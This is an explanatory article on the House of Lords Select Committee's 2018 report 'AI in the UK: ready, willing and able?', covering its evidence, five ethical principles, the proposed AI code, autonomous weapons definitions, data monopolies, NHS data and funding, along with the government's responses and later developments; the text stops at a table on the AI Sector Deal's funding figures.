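# "AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?": the 2018 House of Lords report on artificial intelligence

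## Who wrote the report, on what evidence, and what did it argue?

On 16 April 2018, the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence published *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*, a 183-page report on the economic, ethical and social effects of artificial intelligence (AI) in Britain. Its 74 numbered conclusions and recommendations include a voluntary code of conduct for AI built on five principles, a review of how big technology companies use data, and more support for research and skills. Lord Clement-Jones, who chaired the committee, said that day in UK Parliament's *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee* (2018) that the country would be ready, willing and able if the government followed the recommendations.

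### The committee and its evidence

The House of Lords is the unelected upper chamber of the British Parliament. Like the House of Commons, it leaves detailed inquiries to select committees, small groups of members who take evidence and report back. Commons committees mostly follow the work of government departments. Lords committees take up specialist subjects, according to UK Parliament's *Select Committees*, because peers have more time than MPs and often have expertise in them. Some Lords committees are permanent. The House sets up others, including the AI committee, to examine a single question and closes them within about a year. The Lords called these ad hoc committees at the time, and has called them special inquiry committees since 2019–20, according to Randalls Monitoring's *Lords Special Inquiry Committees* (2025).

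Such a committee can make recommendations but cannot legislate. It can call for witnesses and papers, but it cannot compel ministers to attend, and according to the Institute for Government's *Select committees* it has no real means of punishing anyone else who refuses. It relies on goodwill and reputational pressure. According to UK Parliament's *Lords select committees*, the government must respond to every report in writing, and any peer may take part if the House debates it. An ad hoc committee normally dissolves once it has reported, so its members no longer have a committee through which to follow up on the government's response.

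The House appointed the AI committee on 29 June 2017. Its 13 members included the sociologist Lord Giddens, the film producer Lord Puttnam, the science writer Viscount Ridley and the Bishop of Oxford. The committee issued a call for evidence in July and received 223 written submissions, then questioned 57 witnesses in 22 sessions between October and December. Members visited DeepMind, the London AI company that Google had bought, and spent a day in Cambridge with Microsoft's research laboratory, two start-ups and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, where academics study the long-term risks and opportunities of AI. They also visited the BBC's Blue Room, where a team demonstrates new media technology, and attended a round table of companies at the trade body techUK. The firm ASI Data Science taught them to program a neural network, the brain-inspired software behind most of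 the recent progress in AI.

Most of this evidence was testimony from people and organisations with a stake in the committee's conclusions, and it was of limited help on regulation. TechUK, which represented more than 950 companies, thought existing data protection law was sufficient. The Foundation for Responsible Robotics wanted immediate action to prevent biased algorithms from causing injustice. The law firm Baker McKenzie proposed a staged approach, beginning with ethical frameworks. But the committee remarked that few witnesses on any side could tell it what specific regulation to consider. It concluded that a blanket law on AI would be inappropriate "at this stage" and left the matter to each sector's existing regulators.

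The committee commissioned Angélica Agredo Montealegre, a doctoral student at King's College London, to study past British policy on AI, and printed the result as an appendix. One earlier effort, the Alvey Programme of 1983, had a budget of £350 million over four years, £200 million of it from the government, but failed in its central aim of making British information technology firms more competitive. The committee concluded that governments had set unclear objectives and then neglected to check progress against them, and it asked for annual progress reports to Parliament.

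### The policy already in place

Much of what the committee discussed was already government policy when it reported. That policy came mainly from the Hall-Pesenti Review, an independent review of the British AI industry that the government announced in March 2017. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, and Jérôme Pesenti, then chief executive of the company BenevolentAI, led the review. Their 18 recommendations, published on 15 October 2017, covered skills, research capacity, the use of data and business adoption of AI. In presenting the recommendations, the UK government (2017) gave examples such as smarter scheduling of hospital operations and self-driving cars for hire.

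Six weeks later the government replied in its Industrial Strategy, a white paper (a formal statement of policy) that made AI and data one of four "Grand Challenges" for the country. The government accepted the review's proposal for an AI Council, an industry-led body to promote research, encourage firms to adopt AI and widen the range of people working in it. An Office for AI, run jointly by the business and digital departments, would support the council and co-ordinate policy. The government had set up the Alan Turing Institute in 2015 as a national centre for data science, and now also made it the national research centre for AI. Pesenti told the committee that Turing's name was too famous in AI to bypass, though industry doubted the institute's "efficacy and delivery". David Barber, a fellow of the institute, said that it could not easily take on more AI work with the money it had.

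The fourth body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, was new and had the widest remit. It was to advise the government on the ethics of data and AI. Matt Hancock, the minister who described it to the committee, listed its tasks: an ethical framework, public advocacy for the technology, advice on policy, standards for the use of data, and the development of data trusts, which are repeatable legal frameworks for organisations to share data on agreed terms. Hancock said that the centre would not be a regulator, and that he did not want to give it so much to do at the start that it would be trying to "boil the ocean". Yet his model for it was the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which is a regulator, and the government intended to establish the centre in statute. The committee noticed the mismatch and warned ministers against creating a regulator by accident.

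The government had announced the council, the office, the centre and the institute's new role by the end of November 2017, more than four months before the committee published, so they did not originate with the report. Nicola Perrin, one of the committee's witnesses, had complained of "a proliferation of different bodies" even before the November announcements. To coordinate the new institutions, the committee recommended that the Office for AI write a national policy framework and that the institutions agree their work programmes with one another every quarter.

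### The case for ethical AI

The government had promised in its Industrial Strategy to put the UK "at the forefront of the AI and data revolution". The committee began its central argument by asking what that could mean for a country of Britain's size. It used Goldman Sachs estimates of investment in AI between the first quarter of 2012 and the second quarter of 2016.

| Country | Estimated investment in AI, early 2012 to mid-2016 |
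|---|---|
| United States | $18.2 billion |
| China | $2.6 billion |
| United Kingdom | $850 million |

Britain came third in the world, with less than a twentieth of the American sum. The committee cautioned that such totals are hard to estimate. These were also nearly two years old and predate China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, so they probably understate the gap Britain faced in 2018. Microsoft also told the committee that China and India had each produced 300,000 computer science graduates in one year, compared with 7,000 in the UK.

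Some witnesses concluded that the UK should compete harder. Balderton Capital, an investment firm, wanted more public money for academic research, and the online grocer Ocado argued that China was innovating faster because it legislated less. More witnesses thought the UK could not win on those terms. Pesenti said that the UK was too small to be the best at everything but could still matter if it was "nimble, clever and move[d] quickly". The committee agreed, and called vague talk of the UK "leading" in AI "unrealistic and unhelpful". It admired Canada and Germany for choosing roles that suited their strengths. Canada was spending C$125 million on three institutes and on attracting researchers, and Germany had concentrated on manufacturing.

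The committee wanted Britain to lead on the ethics of AI. It saw a demand among democracies for shared principles and thought the United States and China were unlikely to meet it. The Trump administration appeared uninterested and a few very large companies dominated American development, while China showed little wish to limit the state's use of the technology. Britain had strong computer science and humanities departments, leading law firms, a financial technology sector in which to test ideas, the BBC and a long diplomatic tradition. Researchers at the Leverhulme Centre had also warned of an "AI arms race" in which countries neglect safety, and the committee accepted that Britain's choices would make no difference if the rest of the world did the opposite. It therefore called for a global summit on common rules.

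The first half of this argument is better supported than the second. The spending gap was real on any estimate. But the committee cited no witness for its list of national assets, and it offered no evidence that a reputation for ethics would bring either investment or influence over the companies that build AI. Some of the evidence it received suggests that both would be hard to secure. ORBIT, a British body that studies responsible research in computing, pointed out that the leading firms "can easily change jurisdiction". The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, listed four successful British AI start-ups, including DeepMind, that Google, Apple, Microsoft and Twitter had already bought. British principles for technology owned by foreign companies would depend on those companies, or their governments, adopting them.

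### Narrow AI and "mundane" risks

The committee found no accepted definition of AI, and its respondents supplied dozens. It borrowed the government's definition, technologies that perform tasks otherwise requiring human intelligence, such as visual perception, speech recognition and translation. It added that current systems can usually learn or adapt. Unless it stated otherwise, the committee used "AI" to mean narrow AI, which does particular tasks, sometimes better than people do. It chose this meaning because there had been "little to no progress" on artificial general intelligence, a machine with the whole range of human intellectual abilities or more.

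That is a large judgement to rest on one footnote, which cites written evidence from Michael Wooldridge, head of computer science at Oxford. It did fit with what several researchers told the committee, which was that films and newspapers had frightened the public with distant threats such as superintelligence and drawn attention away from nearer ones. Some feared a backlash like the one against genetically modified crops, so they had an interest in a calmer debate as well as an opinion about the science. In its summary, the committee acknowledged that it had discussed superintelligent machines, but called the real risks and opportunities "far more mundane, yet still pressing".

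The report's judgement about general AI looks weaker now than it did in 2018, when visual perception, speech recognition and translation were mostly the work of separate systems. A single general-purpose model now handles all three and much else. Politicians' views have changed too. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported that in September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the MP Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence. The government declined. But in a written answer on superintelligence later that month, UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister Lord Wood of Anfield accepted that rapidly advancing capabilities bring "serious risks". On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI was nearing a "dangerous tipping point" and could soon improve itself without human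 direction, according to Self (2026), in *Burnham*.

The everyday risks, though, were as pressing as the committee thought. Its report opened with an imagined day in which an MP insists that a video of her attacking her party leader is a fake, experts disagree over whether she is right, and a suspicious email copies the writing style of the reader's partner. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes similar harms as already happening: sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, profiling of prisoners that affects ethnic minorities most, and software that flags workers for discipline without good cause. The Lords committee's mistake in 2018 was to treat attention to everyday risks as a reason to set the rest aside.

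### The government's reply

The Business Secretary presented the government's response to Parliament as a command paper, CM 9645. The web page for it, the UK government's *AI in the UK* (2018), dates its publication to 28 June 2018, twelve days past the two months that governments normally allow themselves to respond. In a covering letter to Lord Clement-Jones, the ministers Gyimah and James (2018) said they were "reassured" that the committee's findings matched the government's own work and the Hall-Pesenti Review. The match is unsurprising, because much of the report dealt with policies that ministers had just announced.

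The UK government's *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018) has 119 numbered paragraphs. It reprints the committee's 74 points in order, under the committee's own headings, and answers them individually or in small groups, so readers can easily check what ministers took up and what they passed over. On Britain's place in the world, for example, ministers replied that they were taking steps to make the UK "a global leader on artificial intelligence", language the committee had found unhelpful. They pointed to the new institutions and to an AI Sector Deal of up to £950 million, launched with industry in April.

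Near the end of its response, the government conceded that nine recommendations concerning the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation had been answered "in part or omitted", because it was still setting up the centre and would soon consult on its role. These included the recommendations on data trusts, on guidance for making AI systems intelligible and on the proposed AI code. For recommendation 57, on helping researchers to prevent misuse of their work, the government referred readers to the final section. That section reprints the recommendation, but the four paragraphs of reply that follow don't deal with misuse.

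## What were the five principles, and how was the AI code meant to work?

The AI code was the main practical idea from the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence for making Britain a leader in ethical AI. It was to be voluntary and to cover any public or private organisation that developed or used AI. The committee suggested five principles as a starting point for whoever drafted the code. In a debate four years later, Lord Clement-Jones told the House of Lords (2022) that the Bishop of Oxford, a committee member, had come up with the idea of having principles. The bishop recalled that there had originally been ten "commandments" and that the committee had reduced the number.

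### The five principles

In the committee's order, and close to its wording, the principles are:

1. People should develop AI "for the common good and benefit of humanity".
2. AI should operate "on principles of intelligibility and fairness".
3. Nobody should use AI to diminish "the data rights or privacy of individuals, families or communities".
4. Every citizen has a right to an education that enables them to "flourish mentally, emotionally and economically alongside artificial intelligence".
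5. Nobody should ever give AI "the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings".

Few people would object to any of these, partly because the committee left most of the terms undefined. "The common good", for example, gives no basis for choosing between the people who gain from a system and the people who lose by it. A retailer that automates its warehouses may cut prices for millions of shoppers and put hundreds of staff out of work, and still sign the code in good conscience. In 2022 the bishop took this principle to mean that government should lead, rather than big technology companies, and that the wealth from AI should be fairly shared. A signatory could reject both of these political positions without breaching the principle as written.

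The committee explained intelligibility, its umbrella term for seeing how a system works (technical transparency) and getting reasons for its decisions (explainability). It treated fairness less carefully. The researcher Ansgar Koene had told the committee that bias is sometimes the whole purpose of a system, as when software picks out frail patients for priority treatment, but that other bias serves no purpose and goes unnoticed until someone looks for it. The committee reported this distinction but left it out of the principle, so a company would have to decide for itself which unequal treatment was unfair.

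The privacy principle extends to families and communities, although data protection law mainly gives rights to individuals. The committee did not explain what data rights a community has, or who could complain on its behalf. The education principle fits oddly into a code for companies, because a software firm can train its own staff but most of the duty to educate citizens would fall on the state. The committee's report states that citizens have the right to be educated, while the press notice from UK Parliament states that they "should have" it, which would mean someone still had to create that right.

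It is hard to define what counts as deception. In the imagined day that opens the committee's report, a bank customer orders a replacement card from "Sarah", who turns out to be software that sounds like a real person. The customer is a little unnerved but does not particularly mind. Whether the bank has given a machine the autonomous power to deceive depends on how long a caller must be fooled and whether the bank intended to fool them, neither of which the committee addressed.

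### Why the committee wanted a single code

Many sets of ethical principles for AI existed by early 2018. IBM had announced three principles in January 2017, and the accounting software firm Sage had announced five that June. DeepMind had set up an ethics unit. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, an international professional body, was writing a series of ethical standards, and the British Standards Institution had published a guide to the ethical design of robots. Google, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM had joined universities and charities in the Partnership on AI, which was trying to agree on best practice. The innovation foundation Nesta had drafted ten principles for public bodies that use algorithms.

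The government also had six principles of its own for data scientists in the public sector, which it had put out to consultation in May 2016 as the Data Science Ethical Framework. When Jerry Fishenden, an expert on digital government, looked again in July 2017, he found no sign of a consultation or of any improvement to the text. Officials announced an update that November. The committee cited this slow progress as a reason to doubt that the government's newer Digital Charter, a programme to agree rules for the online world, would become a code on its own.

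Witnesses from industry wanted more coordination. Kriti Sharma of Sage had taken her company's principles to 1,500 AI developers in London, but told the committee that the effort would fail if firms worked "in silos". She thought the government could help settle a common checklist. The committee also heard that some organisations and public services withheld data from companies because they did not know what was acceptable, so a shared code had a commercial purpose as well as an ethical one.

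Enforcement was a bigger problem. The committee asked Timothy Lanfear, a director at the chipmaker Nvidia, how his company made staff aware of its ethical principles and ensured that they complied. He admitted that he struggled to answer, because "as a technologist it is not my core thinking". The committee thought it unlikely that he was alone. One witness is thin evidence about a whole industry, but the committee cited no company that had given a better answer when it argued for the code.

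Two other witnesses disagreed about whether a voluntary approach could work. The technology entrepreneur Mike Lynch argued that only law and regulation would work, because there was no agreement or precedent on what was acceptable and different people would settle the open questions differently. The venture capitalist Eileen Burbidge thought that good ethics would help businesses, because companies that could show they had ethics boards and reviewed their policies would attract more clients, partners and customers.

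Burbidge's argument depends on customers being able to distinguish companies that follow their principles from those that have only published them, which can be hard from outside. Many people affected by AI are also not customers, such as job applicants, who do not choose the software that screens their applications. Lynch's objection applies to the committee's five principles, which settle few of the open questions he had in mind. But legislators would need to answer the same questions before they could write a good law, so the lack of agreement is also a reason for them to move carefully.

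### How the code would have worked

The committee proposed starting with a voluntary code and leaving open the option of legislation later. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation would draw up and promote the code "with a degree of urgency", with input from the AI Council and the Alan Turing Institute. The code would apply the principles through guidance for whole organisations, questions and checklists for the people who design, build and use AI systems, and concrete examples. Some sectors would need their own versions, with similar language and branding so that the public would recognise the code across sectors.

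Organisations would then sign up to the code. They would need to have considered setting up an ethical advisory board, a light requirement because a company could consider the idea and reject it. An outside body, perhaps the centre, would monitor whether signatories kept to the code and advise them on how to improve. In extreme cases it might withdraw its "seal of approval". If voluntary compliance was not enough, the code could form the basis for statutory regulation.

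The seal was the best part of this design, because Burbidge's customers could have looked for it and signatories would have risked losing it. It was also the least developed part. The committee did not propose inspections, a complaints procedure or a budget, although it knew how such schemes could fail. It had described AdChoices, the advertising industry's voluntary scheme for telling people about targeted adverts, as "largely ineffective". Ministers also did not intend the centre to be a regulator, yet deciding which companies deserve a seal is close to a regulator's work.

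The oversight and the seal appear only in the committee's discussion. The two numbered points on the code don't include them or the five principles. Governments reply to the numbered points, so ministers could answer the committee without mentioning any of the three.

### What happened to the code

The UK government's two-paragraph answer on the code said there were "a number of high level themes emerging" around the ethical use of data and AI, many of which were not new. It said the centre would identify the measures needed to improve how organisations use data and AI, and would choose its projects after a public consultation that summer. The response repeats both paragraphs word for word a few pages later, in the section on recommendations about the centre. Ministers neither accepted nor rejected the code, and they set no date for deciding, although the committee had asked for urgency.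 They had a fair excuse, because the centre was still being set up.

The centre appears never to have produced the code, which was meant to put ethics into practice. In 2020 the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the government on ethical conduct, still counted three different sets of ethical principles for using AI in the public sector, according to the UK Government's *Government Response to the Committee on Standards in Public Life's 2020 Report*. It asked ministers to make clear which set public bodies should follow. That December a follow-up inquiry by the Lords Liaison Committee found that there was now a consensus on ethical AI. With the principles largely settled, it wanted ministers to work out how to build them into AI systems, according to UK Parliament's *No room for government complacency on artificial intelligence, says new Lords report* (2020).

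The best evidence of what the centre did instead is the 2022 debate, in which speakers credited it with a roadmap for AI assurance (independent checks on AI systems) and a joint standard on how public bodies should disclose their use of algorithms. Lord Clement-Jones complained that there seemed to be no way to make public bodies comply with the standard. The Bishop of Oxford, who had sat on the centre's board for three years, went through all five principles in his speech and called them "not perfect, in hindsight", but mentioned no code that had come out of them. The government published a set of principles in a 2023 white paper, but addressed them to regulators.

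### Intelligibility and the diagnostic tool

Intelligibility came with the most demanding test of the five principles. The committee concluded that it was unacceptable to deploy a system that could have "a substantial impact on an individual's life" unless it could generate "a full and satisfactory explanation" for its decisions. Deep neural networks often could not do this, and the committee accepted that organisations might have to delay using them for particular purposes.

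For example, a deep-learning tool that reads chest x-rays for signs of cancer passes each image through many layers of calculation, and even its developers may not know which features led it to flag one patient and clear another. A missed tumour has a substantial impact on someone's life, so a hospital would have to wait for a tool that could generate an explanation for its results, however well the existing one performed and even if a radiologist made the final decision. This requirement went further than data protection law, whose safeguards covered only significant decisions that a machine took alone. Michael Veale, a researcher at University College London, had told the committee that few highly significant decisions are fully automated.

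The committee also wanted regulators in safety-critical fields to be able to require more transparent kinds of AI, "even at the potential expense of power and accuracy". In medical diagnosis, for example, lower accuracy means more missed disease or more false alarms.

The Department of Health and Social Care thought this recommendation was too broad. It expected many of the most important uses of AI in medicine, including diagnosis, to rely on deep learning, and feared that the recommendation would disrupt work already under way. The prime minister had announced a national mission to use AI in early diagnosis only the month before. The government warned that too much emphasis on transparency could discourage the use of AI and so "deny patients access to an important component of their care". The department preferred to work around the lack of transparency by showing how much weight an algorithm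 gives to each input, and by using counterfactuals.

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to be different for the answer to change. If a tool uses age, blood pressure and test results, it might report that it would have cleared a patient whose blood pressure was ten points lower. The doctor can use that information without understanding the calculation. This is harder with an x-ray, because a change to a patch of pixels may not correspond to anything a doctor would recognise. Neither explanation shows whether the answer is right.

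The government and the committee disagreed less than it seemed. The government argued mostly against too much transparency, but the committee had already accepted that full technical transparency might be impossible for some systems and unhelpful in many cases. It preferred explainability, and a counterfactual is a form of explanation. They disagreed about what to do when only a partial explanation is available, with the committee wanting hospitals to wait and the government willing to let them go ahead.

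The department has the better case on diagnosis. Someone with a suspected tumour needs accuracy from a diagnostic tool more than a good explanation, and the committee's test gave accuracy no weight. But the department did not estimate how many patients would benefit, and the techniques it preferred do not establish accuracy either. Researchers at the University of Edinburgh had made a more useful proposal to the committee, that critical systems be licensed only if they pass standardised tests, whatever mechanism they use. Those tests would need to cover different groups of patients, because a tool trained on unrepresentative data can do well on average but badly for some groups.

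The committee's rule makes more sense in court. Chris Reed, a law professor at Queen Mary University of London, told the committee that society might accept an opaque system if the benefits are large and people can be compensated for any loss. He thought transparency should be compulsory where fundamental rights are at stake. If software rates a prisoner as likely to reoffend, the prisoner needs to know the reasons in order to challenge them, however accurate the software is on average.

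### The fifth principle and autonomous weapons

Weapons are the obvious example of machines that can hurt or destroy, and how much the fifth principle would forbid depends on what "autonomous" means. The Ministry of Defence had defined an autonomous system in its September 2017 guidance on unmanned aircraft. Noel Sharkey, a robotics professor at the University of Sheffield, supplied several foreign definitions, which the committee compared with the ministry's.

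| Country | What counts as autonomous |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | A system that understands "higher-level intent and direction" and can choose a course of action without depending on human oversight |
| United States | A weapon that picks and attacks targets with no more human input after someone switches it on |
| Netherlands | A weapon that finds and attacks targets of a set type after a human decides to deploy it, and that nobody can stop once the attack begins |
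| France | A weapon with no human supervision and no link to the chain of command |
| Italy | A weapon that decides by its own learning and rules, adapts independently of its programming and is entirely beyond human control |

The British definition depended on what the machine understands. Sharkey thought this set the bar so high that the definition was meaningless. The ministry stated in the same guidance that the UK had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them, and that such systems were unlikely to exist for many years, if at all. The British definition made this promise easy to keep, whereas under the American definition it would have ruled out far more. Even then, specialists could disagree about particular weapons. Alvin Wilby of the defence company Thales counted Israel's Harpy drone, which can loiter over an area and select a target to attack, as autonomous.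 Sharkey thought it was too simple to count.

The committee concluded that the British definition was "clearly out of step" with most others and weakened the country's voice in international talks. It asked for a panel of military and AI experts to agree a new one within eight months, in line with the definition "used by the rest of the world". The committee was right that Britain was out of step, but it overstated how far other countries agreed. France and Italy also had demanding definitions, though with different criteria from Britain's, and talks at the United Nations had produced no common wording. The Ministry of Defence cited those unfinished talks when it replied that it had "no plans to change the definition".

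The committee was also less firm about autonomous weapons than its fifth principle suggests. It took no position on a ban, which 22 countries already backed, although the word "never" in the principle sounds like support for one. Lord Browne of Ladyton, a Labour peer who campaigns on the issue, said in the 2022 debate that the committee had lacked the capacity to go further and had thought the subject deserved its own inquiry.

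The Lords held that inquiry in 2023 and found that the UK had no operational definition of autonomous weapons, according to UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023). The new committee proposed one close to the American wording, but in the UK Government's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024), ministers declined to adopt any definition. A defence minister defended that refusal in April 2024, arguing that hostile states could use a definition to constrain the research of responsible ones, according to the House of Lords' *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024).

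The government's reasoning had changed since 2018. Its old definition was too narrow to cover any real weapon. By 2024 it feared that a realistic definition would cover too many, including systems that could act autonomously but whose operators prevent them from doing so. It also feared that campaigners would use such a definition as the starting point for a ban. Ministers did commit to "meaningful human control" over the whole life of a weapon, and agreed that responsibility for using one can never pass to a machine. They thought the amount of control needed would depend on the setting, and that a high-speed air defence system, for example, might warrant more autonomy than a weapon in a crowded city.

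## What did the report find on data monopolies, research and skills?

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence thought that British companies were short of the data, money and trained people needed to build AI. Its proposals on these shortages named particular funds, visa categories and deadlines, so the government's reply is easier to judge against them than against the five principles.

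### How data can become a monopoly

Several witnesses described an effect with data similar to a network effect, where a product such as the telephone becomes more useful as more people use it. For example, a search engine can use machine learning to improve its ranking based on which results people click. Better results attract more users, who supply more clicks. A new rival has few clicks to learn from, so its results stay worse and it struggles to attract users. The entrepreneur Mike Lynch told the committee that a company with this advantage could "easily create an advanced competitively defensive position".

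The committee used the term "data monopoly" mainly for Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft, which collect huge amounts of data from their own customers. It admitted in a footnote that "oligopoly" would be more accurate because several large companies were involved. Other organisations have to buy data or make it. Mercedes Bunz, a lecturer at the University of Westminster, gave the example of ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million pictures. At its peak, the project employed 48,940 people to sort them.

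Witnesses disagreed about whether data monopolies were a problem. Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, who regulates data protection, called the dominance of the technology giants "a vexing problem" and said people were increasingly worried about platforms that collect and link all kinds of personal data. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued that there were no data monopolies because data is non-rivalrous, meaning that one company's use of it leaves just as much for others, and customers who give their details to one company can give them to another. IBM thought competition authorities could deal with any abuse after it happened, without special rules for AI.

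The think tank's argument applies to one person's data but not to a whole dataset. A shopper can tell a new retailer what she likes, but she cannot supply the purchase records of millions of other people, which a recommendation system needs to learn from. IBM's approach could be too slow if an advantage in data helps a company gain more of it, since rivals may have closed by the time a regulator proves its case. But the committee did not show that data monopolies were already holding back British start-ups. David Kelnar of the investment firm MMC Ventures told it that the number of AI start-ups founded each year had doubled since 2014. The innovation agency Digital Catapult counted about 600 AI start-ups in the UK, half the European total. Universities, charities and small firms complained that they could not get good data, but the committee had no estimate of how many projects had failed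 for lack of it.

The report urged the government and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces competition law, to "review proactively" how big technology companies use data and whether they monopolise it.

### What happened in competition law

The UK government passed on a reply from the CMA, which did not promise the review but said it was "actively exploring where it can be of most value". The CMA had made the digital economy a priority for 2018–19 and was hiring data scientists and computer experts to help it understand algorithms. It also listed its existing powers over mergers, anti-competitive agreements and abuse of a dominant position. Ministers were already consulting on whether those powers suited digital markets.

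In March 2019 a review for the Treasury, led by the American economist Jason Furman, recommended a new unit to set rules for the most powerful platforms. In July 2020 a CMA study of online platforms and digital advertising found that Google's and Facebook's access to user data made it harder for rivals to compete. Parliament passed the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act in May 2024, and its rules for digital markets took effect in January 2025.

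Under the Act, the CMA can give a company "strategic market status" if it has substantial and entrenched power in a digital activity and a position of strategic significance. The CMA can then set rules for that company, including rules against using data unfairly, without first proving that the company has broken competition law. IBM had argued that this kind of regulation was unnecessary. In October 2025 the CMA gave the status to Google for general search, and to Apple and Google for their mobile platforms. In January 2026 it proposed rules for Google search, one of which would let publishers keep their content out of Google's AI-generated summaries.

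The Act answers the committee's concern only in part. The CMA has to find market power in a particular activity, so a company can hold an enormous dataset and still fall outside the rules. When the CMA designated Google's search business, it included the AI summaries but left out Gemini, Google's AI assistant. The CMA's first designation of any company came more than seven years after the committee's report.

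### Sharing data more widely

The committee also wanted smaller organisations to have more data of their own. The government had already adopted the Hall-Pesenti Review's proposal for data trusts, through which small companies might pool records that are of little use separately. The committee objected that people whose data went into a trust would have no say in how it was run. It suggested consulting them regularly or giving them representatives.

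The committee's account of the proposal is confused. In one paragraph it credited the review with a co-operative model in which people choose to join a trust and help govern it, but in the next it complained that the current plans gave them no voice. The footnote to the first paragraph cites evidence from University College London and two other witnesses, so the committee probably attributed the witnesses' model to the review by mistake.

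Ministers said they would consider how to represent the people concerned. The UK government's *Achievements under the AI Sector Deal* (2021) lists three pilot trusts, on the illegal wildlife trade, on food waste, and on public services in the London borough of Greenwich, but does not mention a permanent one. The first two subjects involve relatively little personal data, so those pilots were poor tests of whether people could help govern the use of their own records.

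Data portability lets people take their data from one company to another. The committee wanted this extended beyond finance "as a matter of urgency", using Open Banking as the model. Since January 2018, Open Banking has required banks to share a customer's financial data with other services, such as a budgeting app, if the customer gives permission. The UK government promised a Smart Data Review to consider similar arrangements in other regulated markets. These could help someone change energy supplier, but would not cover the big technology platforms that worried the committee. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 later gave ministers broader powers to create such schemes. Bunz had warned, however, that individual portability would not be enough to build the large datasets that AI needs.

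Public bodies were another source of data. The committee praised Transport for London for releasing its data through a single point of access, and witnesses credited its live travel data with making apps such as Citymapper possible. Lynch warned that a company could train a system on free health records and then hold the National Health Service (NHS) "to ransom" when selling it the result. The committee therefore asked the Information Commissioner's Office to help public bodies value their data, and wanted it to have the power to review large data deals before they were agreed. Ministers accepted that having an idea of their data's commercial value could help public bodies negotiate, but did not respond to the request for new powers.

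### NHS data after the Royal Free affair

One such deal had recently gone wrong in the NHS. In 2015 the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust began working with DeepMind on Streams, an app to help diagnose acute kidney injury, and provided the personal data of about 1.6 million patients for a trial. In exchange for testing the app, the trust received five years' free use of it. The Information Commissioner's Office ruled in 2017 that the trust had failed to comply with data protection law. The committee and the UK government, in its reply, both noted that Streams used no AI, contrary to many reports, but thought the lessons still applied to AI.

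It was hard to say what the trust should have charged. The radiologist Hugh Harvey pointed to IBM's $1 billion purchase of Merge Healthcare, through which it gained five to six million patients' records. That is roughly $170 to $200 per patient, but the price also included a business, so the NHS could not assume that its records would sell for as much, and many of them were still on paper. Nicola Perrin, who led a project on patient data at the Wellcome Trust, said the public disliked the idea of the NHS selling data but was even more concerned about companies profiting at the expense of the NHS and patients.

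Sharing records also depends on removing details that identify patients. Olivier Thereaux of the Open Data Institute warned that AI could re-identify people very efficiently, for instance by comparing the records with other datasets. Denham thought it unrealistic to demand perfection and said there was "anonymisation that is sufficient". The committee agreed with her for most purposes. Removing more information can also make a dataset less useful for research.

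The committee feared that hospitals making separate deals would undersell their data or fail to protect it. It asked for a national framework by the end of 2018, with access for small companies and a way for patients to opt out. It also asked the NHS to digitise its records in consistent formats by 2022. The government said work on both was under way but did not commit to either date. Its main digital programme, worth over £4 billion, was "undergoing re-prioritisation".

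The health department published an initial code of conduct for data-driven technology in September 2018 and principles for data deals the following year. Together these covered much of what the committee wanted from a framework. In April 2025 the government and Wellcome announced up to £600 million for a national Health Data Research Service that would give researchers a single point of access.

### Money for start-ups and research

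The committee heard conflicting evidence on whether AI start-ups lacked money. The venture capitalist Eileen Burbidge said there was no shortage of capital at any stage. Libby Kinsey, co-founder of Project Juno, said European investors had smaller funds than American ones and took fewer risks. James Wise of Balderton Capital thought the worst funding gap came between the launch of a university spin-out and its first product.

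The committee concluded that investment was scarcest when companies wanted to expand. It relied partly on conversations with technology companies, which stand to gain from more investment. It recommended reserving part of a new £2.5 billion fund at the state-owned British Business Bank for small and medium-sized AI companies. It cited the Green Investment Bank as a precedent, which had committed up to £3.4 billion to 100 projects by March 2017 and attracted £8.6 billion of private money. However, the National Audit Office found that the responsible department had no clear criteria for judging whether the bank was achieving its environmental aims.

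The UK government refused, saying that the fund was "sector agnostic and demand-led". This was consistent with the committee's own finding that British AI had flourished largely without government direction. Ministers later became more willing to favour the sector, and in 2025 set aside up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit to support British AI.

Private investment has also grown. The UK government's *Investment in British AI companies hits record levels* reports £2.9 billion in a single year, with an average deal of £5.9 million. The committee's guide to investment rounds gives a typical range of £2–5 million for a company's first main round and £7–10 million for its second, so the average deal falls between the two. Later rounds can reach hundreds of millions. The record total is therefore weak evidence that British companies can now raise enough money to scale up without going abroad.

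The committee also asked for a review of incentives to ensure they helped smaller firms. Companies claiming under the schemes for large firms accounted for 80% of the research spending that qualified for tax relief. Many AI start-ups probably could not claim, because applying an established technique to a new industry did not count as research. In reply, ministers listed existing measures, including an increase to 12% in the tax credit aimed at larger companies (misprinted as 1.2% in their response).

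Universities usually take a substantial share of a spin-out company in return for patents and support, but an AI spin-out may have no patents and depend mostly on its founders' expertise. The committee wanted the Alan Turing Institute to advise universities on clearer and more consistent terms. The government agreed that universities should set out their policies clearly, but it cited research that current approaches were "working reasonably well" and gave the institute only general encouragement. In 2023 an independent review recommended that universities usually take no more than 10% of spin-outs with little intellectual property, such as many software firms, and the government accepted its recommendations.

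### How much of the Sector Deal was new money?

For new spending, ministers pointed to the AI Sector Deal. Their reply divides its £950 million in two different ways.

| Where the figures appear | New money | Existing budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Reply, paragraph 53 | £525 million | £421 million |
| Reply, paragraph 113 | £603 million | £342 million |
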